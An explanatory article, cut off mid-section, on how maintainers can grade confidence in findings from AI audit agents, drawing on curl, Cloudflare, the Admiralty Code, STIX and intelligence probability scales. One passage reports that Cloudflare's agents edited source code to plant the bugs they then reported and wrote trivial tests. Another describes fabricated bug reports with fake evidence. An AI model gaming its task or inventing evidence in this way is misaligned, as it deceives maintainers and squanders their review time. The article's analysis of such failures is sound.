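# Grading confidence in AI-assisted safety audits of software

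## What AI audit agents report and why their findings need grading

A software audit is a search for ways a program can fail or do harm. People have long audited software by reading its code, with help from tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of malformed input and check for crashes. Since 2024, AI models have taken over a growing share of this work. An audit agent is a model with tools that let it read source code or inspect a running system and report problems. Each reported problem is called a finding and includes a location, an explanation and sometimes evidence. A finding is only a candidate until somebody else has checked it.

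A finding may describe a fault, meaning code that behaves wrongly, whether or not anyone could come to harm. A fault is also a vulnerability if an attacker could use it to cause harm within the project's threat model (its statement of which attackers and misuses it defends against). The maintainers, the people responsible for the project, have to triage each finding by deciding whether the problem is real and how urgent it is.

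Reviewing an AI audit's findings can cost far more than producing them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an estimate from Contrast Security that an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in model fees and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, the review would cost $128,000, before any fixes. The half hour looks optimistic to judge by the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, and who has found that each report takes hours to days. At those prices, readers have to choose which findings to review first and how much to trust the ones they haven't reviewed.

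### One audit from start to finish

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company runs its audits. The company began with a "skill", about 450 lines of instructions for a coding agent to run an audit in seven phases.

Three research agents first map the code in parallel and describe its architecture. Then a "hunter" agent for each class of attack, such as injected commands or corrupted memory, is told to break the code rather than review it. Validators try to disprove the hunters' findings. Findings they can't disprove go into a written report for people and a machine-readable file with a fixed format. A script checks only the file's format, so a false finding with all its fields filled in would pass. In the sixth phase, a fresh agent compares every finding with the source code again. In the last phase, the skill submits the remaining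 findings to an internal tracking system.

The version that Cloudflare later released has six phases, ending with the report, and no agent checks its own findings. According to Cloudflare's *security-audit-skill*, every record in the machine-readable file has one of three verdicts. "Confirmed" means the agents traced the problem through the source and observed a result. "Needs validation" means one specific fact is missing, and "rejected" means a verifier disproved the candidate finding.

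Cloudflare caught agents editing the source code to make their attacks work, then reporting the bugs they had created. Other agents wrote tests that showed only that a function designed to run commands does so. So an agent hunting for bugs must now name the attacker and the boundary the attacker crosses before it can report a finding.

The skill grew into a harness, which is the software around a model that assigns its tasks, runs its tools and filters its output. By June 2026 this harness had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from a second harness brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare's agents removed 5,442 of these as duplicates and set aside another 1,154 as misfiled or low-risk, which left 7,245 for engineers to act on. Surviving validation means only that another agent tried and failed to disprove the finding, which is weaker evidence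 than a maintainer's agreement.

### Precision, recall and the rest, in one example

Suppose a program contains 80 vulnerabilities. An audit agent reports 200 findings, and 50 of them are true. A second agent then tries to disprove all 200 and accepts the 55 it can't disprove.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the second agent | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Not cleared | 10 | 135 | 145 |
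| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Precision is the share of reported findings that are true, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. Recall is the share of existing problems that the audit finds, here 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. A maintainer who reads only the 55 cleared findings gets a precision of 73% (40 out of 55), but recall falls to 50% because the second agent rejected ten real vulnerabilities along with false ones.

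The base rate is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, before anyone weighs the evidence for this one. If past audits went the same way, the base rate for a new finding from this agent is 25%. The likelihood ratio measures what a piece of evidence adds: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The second agent clears 80% of true findings and 10% of false ones, so its clearance has a likelihood ratio of 8. The two combine by a simple rule:

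odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 3, or 73%, as in the table. If the second agent has the same error rates on a project where only 5% of reports are true, the odds start at 1 to 19 and end at 8 to 19. That is about 30%, so a cleared finding is still more likely to be false than true.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. If the first agent had put "90% sure" on each of the 55 cleared findings, it would be overconfident, because only 73% are true. An agent that wrote "25%" on all 200 findings would be perfectly calibrated, but its numbers wouldn't help a maintainer choose among them.

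None of these terms describes severity, which is how much harm a problem could do if it is real. The instructions in Cloudflare's *Security Audit* keep severity separate from confidence by giving a severity only to confirmed findings. The drawback is that a one-in-five chance that strangers can take over every account deserves attention before a certain but trivial leak, and a maintainer cannot see that if the first has no severity. Mixing severity with confidence is worse. curl used to pay from $500 for a low-severity flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports Stenberg's explanation that this was why every report arrived marked critical. Honest ratings can also be wrong. According to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl's maintainers rated as low the one finding that an Anthropic scan had rated medium.

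### "There is a flaw here" and "this always holds"

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported that a malicious server could make curl run code of its choosing. The cause was a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already released. Tong's report included a packaged environment in which anyone could reproduce the problem, and the curl team confirmed it within hours, as Stenberg recounts. An attack in the wild would need a string of unlikely conditions, but these affect only the flaw's severity, because a single working example is enough to prove that a flaw exists.

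Other safety claims are that a system always does something. No number of examples can prove such a claim, though one counterexample would disprove it. Suppose a company deploys an AI agent to handle customer refunds and requires every action the agent takes to be logged. An auditor compares 10,000 actions with the log and finds them all there. This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the next action will be logged, since that action may be the first to run while the logging service is restarting. To prove the claim, somebody would have to show that the agent can reach its tools only through a component that writes the log entry first, and that the component cannot fail silently.

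Most findings claim that a flaw exists, including those that report a breach of an "always" rule. An audit that finds nothing is rarely enough evidence that the program has no flaws of the kind the agent looked for. In Cloudflare's tests, a single run of the skill found only about half of the bugs that repeated runs found.

### How good the agents are

In the November 2026 survey *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues sorted the published evidence on AI in vulnerability research by how much of each task a human still had to do and how often the results held up. AI agents searched more than 50,000 sources, and two of the researchers reviewed each of the 128 dated results on the resulting map. They conclude that agents can now find vulnerabilities in real software, and prove them real, without human intervention and with the precision of a human expert. Where nobody has published an expert's precision,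 they assume it is about 90%. Their conclusion covers both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the leading laboratories' restricted systems.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has found vulnerabilities in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of its findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. A harness running the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 94.5% on a production codebase in October 2026. Progress has been quick. In June 2025, the security agent XBOW had 886 closed reports on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report vulnerabilities to organisations, and the recipients judged 72% of them genuine.

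All of these figures measure precision. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because people can check every finding a system delivers, but nobody knows what it missed. Cloudflare publishes no recall figure, for the same reason.

The 90% figure describes the best systems on the targets for which results exist, so maintainers can't assume it holds for the next report they receive. Across the projects in the survey, the share of reports confirmed ranges from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The finder's name has also become a weaker guide to a report's reliability, since 70% of the credits in 2026's public vulnerability records went to people or groups with no earlier credit. There are also more reports than the people responsible for them can handle. The public list of disclosed vulnerabilities gained 89,749 records between January and October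 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few of these records name the tool used, so the share due to AI is uncertain. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, 5 to 26% led to a fix, although bulk reports fared badly before AI agents too.

### What changed at curl

Stenberg estimated that one in six security reports to curl used to describe a real vulnerability. By the time of the talk that Brockmeier covered, in early 2026, the rate had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

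Many of the bad reports were made up. In May 2025 someone reported a novel attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic, and included a proof of concept, details of the test environment and the output of a debugging session. The function central to the report did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it. The report appeared to contain good evidence, but a language model can fabricate such evidence as easily as it writes prose.

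The project tried making reporters declare their use of AI on a form, and got honest answers for three or four reports. It also tried bans, which people evaded with new accounts, and public shaming, which helped a little. On 1 February 2026 it closed the bounty and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. A few days later Stenberg thought ending the payments might not make much difference. The move to GitHub proved a mistake, and Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again* that the project would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without reward money.

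The reports then got better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, at or above its 2024 level, and that invented reports were no longer a problem. In the autumn, Stenberg described invented reports as practically gone since spring, even though all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent.

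Closing the bounty may have driven away some people who sent junk hoping for money. That can't fully explain the trend, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw it too. Better models and better harnesses around them are the more likely cause.

The 15% confirmed rate and the survey's 90% measure different things. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl identified what the maintainers call "just a bug", a real fault that they did not accept as a vulnerability. Most reports are therefore roughly right about the code, but many are wrong about what its behaviour means for security.

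Better reports have not made maintainers' work easier. A maintainer can dismiss an invented report by searching for the function it names, but an accurate one needs real analysis. Stenberg (2026) writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the curl team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 in order to recover. Since 26 October, the team has asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity problems in public so that outsiders can help judge them. Length, detail and fluent English no longer help maintainers sort reports, because nearly every report now has them.

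There are four competing proposals for a better way to grade findings. First, auditors could rate the reliability of a source and the credibility of its claim on separate scales, as intelligence analysts do. Second, they could give each finding a probability, in standard words or as a number. Third, they could require a proof with every report, as some bounty programmes do. Fourth, readers could use an agent's own stated confidence if it matched how often the agent's findings prove true.

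## Grading the source and the claim separately: the Admiralty Code

Intelligence services, like software maintainers today, had more reports than they could check. During the Second World War, the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed a system, usually called the Admiralty Code, that gave every report a letter for the source and a number for the information. NATO adopted the system, and *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as widely used in defence and security since the 1940s.

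The letter is a grade for source reliability, the track record of whoever or whatever supplied the report. The number is a grade for information credibility, which depends on how plausible this particular report is and whether other evidence supports it. A B3 report comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true. Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues, in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, reproduce NATO's definitions, which come to this:

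| Letter | Source reliability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally, and deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Has proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Nobody has used this source before |

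| Number | Information credibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The report certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | The source may not be independent, but earlier reports make the claim likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a higher grade, but no conflict with known behaviour |
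| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The grader has no basis for a judgement |

An F for a source or a 6 for a claim means that the grader has no basis for judging it, not that it ranks lowest, so an F source may turn out to be more reliable than a C source.

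Graders must judge the letter and the number independently, because an excellent source can make a claim that earns a 5, and a bad source can report a fact that others confirm.

This rule guards against counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, an audit agent's 25% record and a second agent's clearance together gave odds of 8 to 3, or 73%. Suppose a grader assigns a credibility grade that represents this 73%. A reader who then marks the finding down for the agent's poor record counts that record twice and ends up at odds of 8 to 9, or 47%. With a good source, the same error makes confidence too high. A 90% record and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 together justify about 95%, but counting the record twice gives more than 99%.

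The definitions make the rule hard to follow. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) explains the number, which the US Army called "accuracy", as an estimate of how likely the report is to be true, given everything else that is known. Anyone estimating that probability would want to use the source's record, which the rule forbids. The number scale also mixes two questions. Grade 1 is about where the support came from, while grades 2 to 5 are about how likely the report is. If a few sources confirm each other in reporting something highly improbable, to use Samet's example, the report earns a 1, although a plausible, unconfirmed report might be more likely to be true.

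### What counts as the source of an agent's finding

An informant is the same person from one report to the next, but an audit agent is a model inside a harness, and its operator can replace either overnight. The letter should therefore belong to a particular model version in a particular harness version. When Cloudflare began requiring its hunters to name an attacker before reporting a finding, different findings got through even though the model stayed the same. A letter for the model alone would not reflect that change.

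The person who submits a report should count toward the source grade only if they change what maintainers receive. A submitter who reruns each attack and discards the failures has their own track record to grade, but if they only paste an agent's output into a form, the agent's record is the one that matters. Maintainers often can't tell which kind of submitter they are dealing with, as the curl project found when it asked reporters to declare their use of AI. They then have to grade the submitter, and a newcomer gets an F, which means that their reliability cannot be judged.

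Assigning any other letter requires a record of past findings that gives the model and harness versions, the class of flaw and the maintainers' verdict for each. Samet suggested rating a frequently used source's reliability separately for each category of information it supplies. Separate ratings are at least as necessary for agents as for informants. Suppose maintainers have judged 65 findings from one agent. Of the 40 that reported memory errors, 36 were true. Of the 25 that reported missing access checks, six were true. The overall rate of 65% seems to fit "fairly reliable", but the agent is right 90% of the time about memory errors and 24% of the time about missing access checks.

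The drawback of splitting the record is that each part rests on fewer verdicts. An agent that is right only 60% of the time still has about a one-in-eight chance of getting its first four findings in a class right.

A source's good record on easy claims may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on hard ones. Ulicny and colleagues compare a source who correctly reports that a man is in a café with one who correctly reports that an army is preparing to invade. Judged on those reports alone, the two sources would count as equally reliable. An agent could likewise earn an A for fifty correct reports of missing length checks before it first reports that a stranger can take over the server.

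A new model version starts at F, the grade for a source nobody has used before. The old version's record came from a different model, which may have made different mistakes. Ulicny and colleagues object that this rule treats all new sources as equally suspicious, when most people are comfortable with indirect estimates of reliability. They add that NATO's scheme assumes a fairly small set of known sources with few newcomers, and that nobody can infer anything if every report is an F6. Their objection applies fairly strongly to software, where newcomers now receive most of the credits for published vulnerabilities.

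A developer can build a track record for a new model version within days by running it over code whose flaws maintainers have already judged, whereas nobody can send an informant back to redo last year's work. The flaws should be unpublished, because the model's training data may include published ones. Until somebody runs such a test, the old version's record is a reasonable starting estimate, provided readers can see that it belongs to the old version.

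On the number scale, NATO's wording for grade 1 means that an agent can't confirm its own finding. A second run of the same model is not a different source, and neither is a validator that uses the same model, so a finding supported only by their agreement can be graded 2 at most. Whether agreement from another company's model would justify a better grade depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. A finding marked "confirmed" in Cloudflare's records may be no more than a 2 under the Admiralty Code, because the verdict rests on the work of Cloudflare's own agents.

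### Three findings with grades

Suppose the agent with 65 verdicts and a newly released model version both audit a program that sends invoices. Between them, they report three findings.

The older agent reports that a malformed attachment makes the program write outside its allocated memory. A fuzzer has been testing the same function for two years without causing a crash. The older agent also reports that customers can open each other's invoices by changing a number in the web address. A week earlier, a customer had complained of seeing a stranger's invoice, and the agent had no access to that complaint. The new model version reports that a third-party component leaks encryption keys. It inferred this from the component's manual because neither it nor the maintainers can read the component's code.

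| Finding | Grade | Reason for the letter | Reason for the number | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error | B4 | 36 of 40 memory findings were true | Two years of fuzzing without a crash | Ask the agent for an attachment that triggers the error |
| Missing access check | D1 | 6 of 25 access findings were true | A customer saw the problem independently | Check that both reports describe the same flaw, then fix it |
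| Leaking keys | F6 | New model version | Nothing to compare the claim with | Ask the supplier, and test the new version on past cases |

The access finding should come first, even though it has the worse of the two reliability letters that are based on a track record. The agent is usually wrong about access checks, but the complaint does not depend on the agent.

### Whether people keep the two scales apart

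The first evidence comes from a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968. As Samet recounts, fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of the grades given, 87% had a matching letter and number, such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74%.

Even if graders made no mistakes, the source and claim grades should match more often than chance, because a source counts as reliable when its reports tend to be true. Samet adds that when a grader knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But a grade shared by three in four reports is almost useless for choosing among them.

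Baker and Mace then gave grading problems to officers on an intelligence course. The officers' grades differed from the school's about one time in seven for the source's reliability and about half the time for the claim's credibility. Giving them a flow chart of simple questions did not improve their results.

Samet studied what the grades meant to the people who used them. Thirty-seven army captains who were close to finishing a course for intelligence officers did the same written tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, a computer fault had supposedly erased half of each grade, and the captains estimated the missing half. If the scales were independent, knowing that a source was a B would not help them guess the number. Ten captains answered as if they were. The other 27 thought a matching grade was the most likely, and that grades further from it were less likely. When Samet asked directly,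 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

In another task, the captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps and chose between two conflicting reports. One report always had the better letter for reliability, and the other had the better number for credibility. The captains went by the number in 72% of their choices in the first session and 78% in the second. They also assigned a probability to each combination of grades. Each step down in credibility lowered the probability by about 15 percentage points, and each step down in reliability lowered it by about 7. By their average estimates, the missing access check (D1) would have an 81% chance of being real and the memory error (B4) a 48% chance.

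The captains largely agreed on how to rank the grades, but the individual figures behind those averages varied widely. Their figures for "fairly reliable" ran from 40% to 80%, as did those for "possibly true". Users in general may be even less consistent, because Samet excluded 12 officers who gave incoherent answers.

### What happens when the grades conflict

Fifty years later, Kelly and colleagues showed pairs of grades, with no report attached, to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and then to 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely such information was to be accurate, how informative and trustworthy it would be, and how likely they would be to use it. A better letter raised the ratings about as much as a better number did. The number made more difference when the source was good.

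The researchers also compared mirror-image pairs, such as A5 and E1, to see which grade counted for more. The analysts thought E1 somewhat more likely to be accurate. They showed no clear preference in the two milder conflicts (A3 against C1, and C5 against E3), and the public showed none in any of the three. The captains had favoured the number much more strongly. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the setting, since Samet gave the captains a plausible report to judge, while their own participants saw only grades. Maintainers always have the report in front of them, so in that respect they are closer to the captains.

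The wording of the question mattered too. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts favoured the better source in all three comparisons and the public did so in two, even though the question was not about the source. People asked on a triage form whether a finding is "trustworthy" may therefore answer with their opinion of the agent. It is safer to ask whether the finding is likely to be true. That question is also closer to what people act on, since in both experiments only the accuracy rating consistently predicted whether people would use the information.

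Participants answered three of the questions twice so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person was. In earlier experiments, 57 analysts had been less consistent when the letter and number conflicted. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the error measure caused this, because it tends to give lower errors for answers near 0 or 100, where people put A1 and E5. They devised a new measure that mildly penalises extreme answers instead. On this measure, both groups had the lowest average error on moderately mismatched grades such as A3, and the analysts had the highest on grades that matched. The old data showed the same pattern when rescored.

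A result that reverses when the measure changes is weak evidence either way. A fairer test compares grades for which people give similar middling answers, namely C3, whose letter and number match, with A5 and E1, whose letter and number conflict. In the old data, people's answers were more consistent for C3 than for E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could have been due to chance. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, so there is no good reason yet to avoid grades like D1 for fear of confusing readers.

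Neither Samet nor Kelly and colleagues could test whether the grades were right, because the grades weren't about real events. An audit team could, because maintainers eventually confirm or reject many findings. The team would only have to count how many of the findings it graded B2 turned out to be true.

### One number or two grades

Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* that existing evaluation methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". Someone uses their judgment to choose a grade such as B4, but the grade looks like a measurement, and the reader can't see how it was chosen.

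For the memory error in the invoice program, an agent that is right 90% of the time could be called "completely" or "usually" reliable. Two years of fuzzing without a crash could "tend to conflict" with the finding or merely fail to support it. Another grader could reasonably have chosen A3 over B4, which on the captains' averages would raise confidence in the finding from 48% to 74% without any change in the evidence.

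Published versions of the scale also differ. NATO describes a D source as unreliable more often than not, which puts the cutoff at about 50% accuracy. According to Ulicny and colleagues, a related military data standard treats a source as "not usually reliable" if it is less than 70% accurate over time. An agent that is accurate 65% of the time would be a D under the data standard and at least a C under NATO's.

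Irwin and Mandel propose replacing all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context, and having evaluators give a numerical estimate of how likely the information is to be accurate. Samet had proposed something similar in 1975: a single figure for the likelihood that a report is true, based on everything known about it, including the source's record. Of the 37 captains, 21 also favoured a single scale. With a figure, readers don't have to guess what "possibly true" means, and someone can later check whether 70% of the claims rated at 70% turned out to be true. Samet warned that raters might struggle to produce figures that pass this check, and recommended training them with feedback on their results.

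The best reply is that a single figure doesn't show the reason for doubt. *MISP Taxonomies* (Keirstead, 2016) reproduces an email from Dave Cridland of the software company Surevine, who was helping to design a format for sharing threat reports. Cridland pointed out that a plausible claim from an unreliable source needs corroboration, while an unlikely claim from a reliable source might call for asking the source for more information. Both claims could be rated 50%, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure which kind of claim it was.

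Cridland is right about this, but the two kinds of information can be kept apart without the labels A to F and 1 to 6. The memory finding could state that maintainers had confirmed 36 of the agent's 40 earlier memory findings, mention the two years of fuzzing, and give a probability based on both. A reader would know what to do next, as Cridland wants, and would also have the number that Irwin and Mandel ask for. Samet proposed something similar, in which the army would have continued to keep a reliability record for each source alongside the single figure. The threat-intelligence platform OpenCTI already displays the reliability grade next to a separate confidence level from 0 to 100.

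### How STIX turns the code into a number

Security teams exchange information about attacks in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a machine-readable format from the standards body OASIS. The current text, *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), has a record type for vulnerabilities, so auditors could use the format to share findings too. Publishers can give a record a confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 100 that shows how sure they are that the record is correct.

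The threat-intelligence firm dogesec lists the values for each Admiralty credibility grade. *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds the range each value represents. The table's last column shows the average probability that the army captains gave to the same grade when they saw it without a letter.

| Information credibility | STIX confidence | Range | Captains' average |
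|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Confirmed by other sources | 90 | 80–100 | 93% |
| 2 Probably true | 70 | 60–79 | 79% |
| 3 Possibly true | 50 | 40–59 | 61% |
| 4 Doubtful | 30 | 20–39 | 38% |
| 5 Improbable | 10 | 0–19 | 21% |
| 6 Truth cannot be judged | No value | None | Not asked |

The conversion assumes that the grades are evenly spaced, which Cridland thought uncertain. The captains' averages give the assumption some support, since adjacent grades are 14 to 23 points apart, compared with a uniform 20 in STIX, although each average is higher than the STIX value. But these are only averages of what people took the words to mean, and individual captains differed widely.

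The conversion also drops the letter, which is a more serious problem. dogesec complains that STIX has no simple, standard way to represent the full code. The missing access check would have a confidence of 90 and the memory error 30, but a reader couldn't tell from either score that the agent is usually wrong about access and usually right about memory. The leaking keys would have no score. Since the score is optional, a reader couldn't tell whether the publisher had tried and failed to judge the claim or had just left the field empty.

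Converting a confidence score into an Admiralty grade is riskier than the reverse. In the emails that Keirstead reproduces, John Wunder of the research organisation MITRE imagines a user setting a report's confidence to "high" in one tool and another tool translating that into an Admiralty 1. "But was it actually confirmed by other sources?" Wunder asks. Audit agents could cause this problem routinely. If an agent scored its own finding at 95, any tool that converts scores into Admiralty grades would mark the finding as confirmed by other sources, even if nobody else had looked at it.

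CISA shows how far an automated grade can drift from the original definitions. Its program grades indicators, which are signs of an attack such as a suspicious internet address, and uses only the credibility half of the code, with no regard to who submitted them. For an indicator that the submitter has labelled malicious, the program works through a series of checks and stops at the first match:

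1. If the indicator is on a list of known harmless ones, it is "improbable".
2. If the organisation has observed it directly, it is "confirmed".
3. If an analyst has verified it before, it is "probably true".
4. If another source confirms it, it is "possibly true".
5. If none of these applies, it is "doubtfully true".

Under CISA's rules, an indicator that another source supports scores 50, but NATO defines grade 1 by such support, and STIX converts grade 1 to 90. An indicator nobody knows anything about scores 30, whereas a NATO grader could give it a 6 and leave the score blank. Because CISA publishes its rules, a careful recipient can allow for the difference. If an audit tool gives scores from 0 to 100 without such rules, readers can't tell whether a 90 means that a second source agreed or only that the agent reported high confidence.

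## Stating a probability in standard words or numbers

The simplest way to avoid this confusion is to have the number mean only the probability that the claim is true. As a compromise, American, British and NATO intelligence analysts choose from a short list of words, and an official table gives the range of probabilities for each word.

### Kent's scale

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent tells the story in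 his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* and admits that the board members' failure to understand one another shook him most.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each. These distinctions were finer than their evidence could support, so they started again from the odds and settled on five bands.

The scale leaves out the word "possible", which Kent reserved for important matters on which analysts had no evidence for any odds. He wanted nobody to modify it with words like "serious" or "distinct". Its listed synonyms include "could", "may" and "might", which are common in security reports. For example, "This could allow an attacker to run code" gives no odds. Such wording would suit the invoice program's leaking keys, since nobody involved could read the component's code. But Kent warned that readers stop noticing "possible" if writers attach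 it to many minor matters.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense of the odds, and that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. Their view largely prevailed at the time. According to a CIA note introducing Kent's essay, the attempt to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

Vague wording can mislead decision-makers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

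### The American and British scales

The current American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, called the probability yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Kent, 1964 | Directive 203 | British yardstick |
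|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to just under 100% |
| | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% |
| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
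| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0% to 5% |

The British bands are approximate and have gaps between them, so no term covers a probability of 50% or 78%. "Realistic possibility" breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible", although the yardstick does give the phrase a range.

"Likely" starts at 55% on both official scales, but *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). If an audit agent writes "likely" without naming a scale, the word could mean anything from 55% to 100%.

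### Why the directive separates likelihood from confidence

Directive 203 requires analysts to explain both how likely a judgment is and their analytic confidence, meaning how confident they are in the basis for the judgment. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads is only 50%, but anyone can state that figure with high confidence.

Suppose an agent audits a clinic's booking program and reports two findings, each with a probability of 70%.

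One of the agent's findings is that two patients who book at the same instant can get the same appointment. Maintainers have judged 120 timing faults reported by this version of the agent and confirmed 84 (70%). The agent has read all the relevant code, and nothing about this finding makes it seem more or less likely to be correct than the others.

The other is that anyone on the internet can download patient records from the program's export page. The page's code doesn't check whether a visitor has logged in. But the clinic's gateway, which filters traffic entering its network, may block outsiders before they reach the page. The agent can't see the gateway's settings, so its 70% is mostly a guess that the gateway lets outsiders through.

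Both findings are "likely" on the American and British scales, but analytic confidence is high for the double booking and low for the patient records. If maintainers rejected the agent's next five timing faults, its record would be 84 out of 125, and the estimate for the double booking would fall only to 67%. A quick check of the gateway's settings would move the estimate for the patient records close to 0% or 100%, so the clinic should do that before anything else about the patient records. The double booking can't be checked as quickly, because faults that depend on split-second timing are hard to trigger on purpose.

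Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University, part of the US intelligence community, traces the rule's history in a paper released in 2024. In the early 2000s, American estimates increasingly included confidence levels without defining them, as did the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. A 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state their confidence but still didn't define it, and senior readers complained that they couldn't follow the result. In 2013, ODNI's Robert Cardillo issued guidance that separated confidence from likelihood, and the 2015 directive made this a rule.

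The rule didn't end the confusion. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, which included a scale of probability words but used none of them in its key judgments. The agencies instead stated "high confidence" or "moderate confidence", so readers had to guess the probability.

The National Intelligence University raises the deeper problem that much the same factors determine both probability and confidence. In its example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then declares low confidence in that judgment. This makes no sense, because somebody with a weak basis for a judgment shouldn't be almost certain of it. The paper also suggests that analysts mark most of their work "moderate", much as army graders marked most reports B2.

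A bare label of high, moderate or low therefore adds little. The British system is more useful because a written statement accompanies the label. Analysts choose the label by assessing their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. In the statement, they name the specific source of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, explain how to reduce it. For the patient records, the clinic learns more from "the agent could not read the gateway's settings" than from "low confidence".

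### How differently people read the same word

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey from Kent's time, found general agreement among readers on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

The largest test comes from climate science. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, people interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

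Some participants could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range printed beside the word. Printing the range raised the average overlap between people's interpretations and the official ranges from 18.5% to 33.6%. Part of the problem is that the IPCC defines "likely" as anything above 66%, which includes "very likely". Budescu also found that the official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were narrower and more extreme than the ranges people ordinarily give them. When Budescu's team redrew the boundaries to fit the American answers, the share of British and Australian answers that fell in the right range rose from 26% to about 40%.

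Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the words of Directive 203, whose ranges don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports. Each participant gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the author meant. Some saw only the words. Others could also see the range by clicking through to a table, resting the mouse pointer on the word, or reading it in brackets in the sentence.

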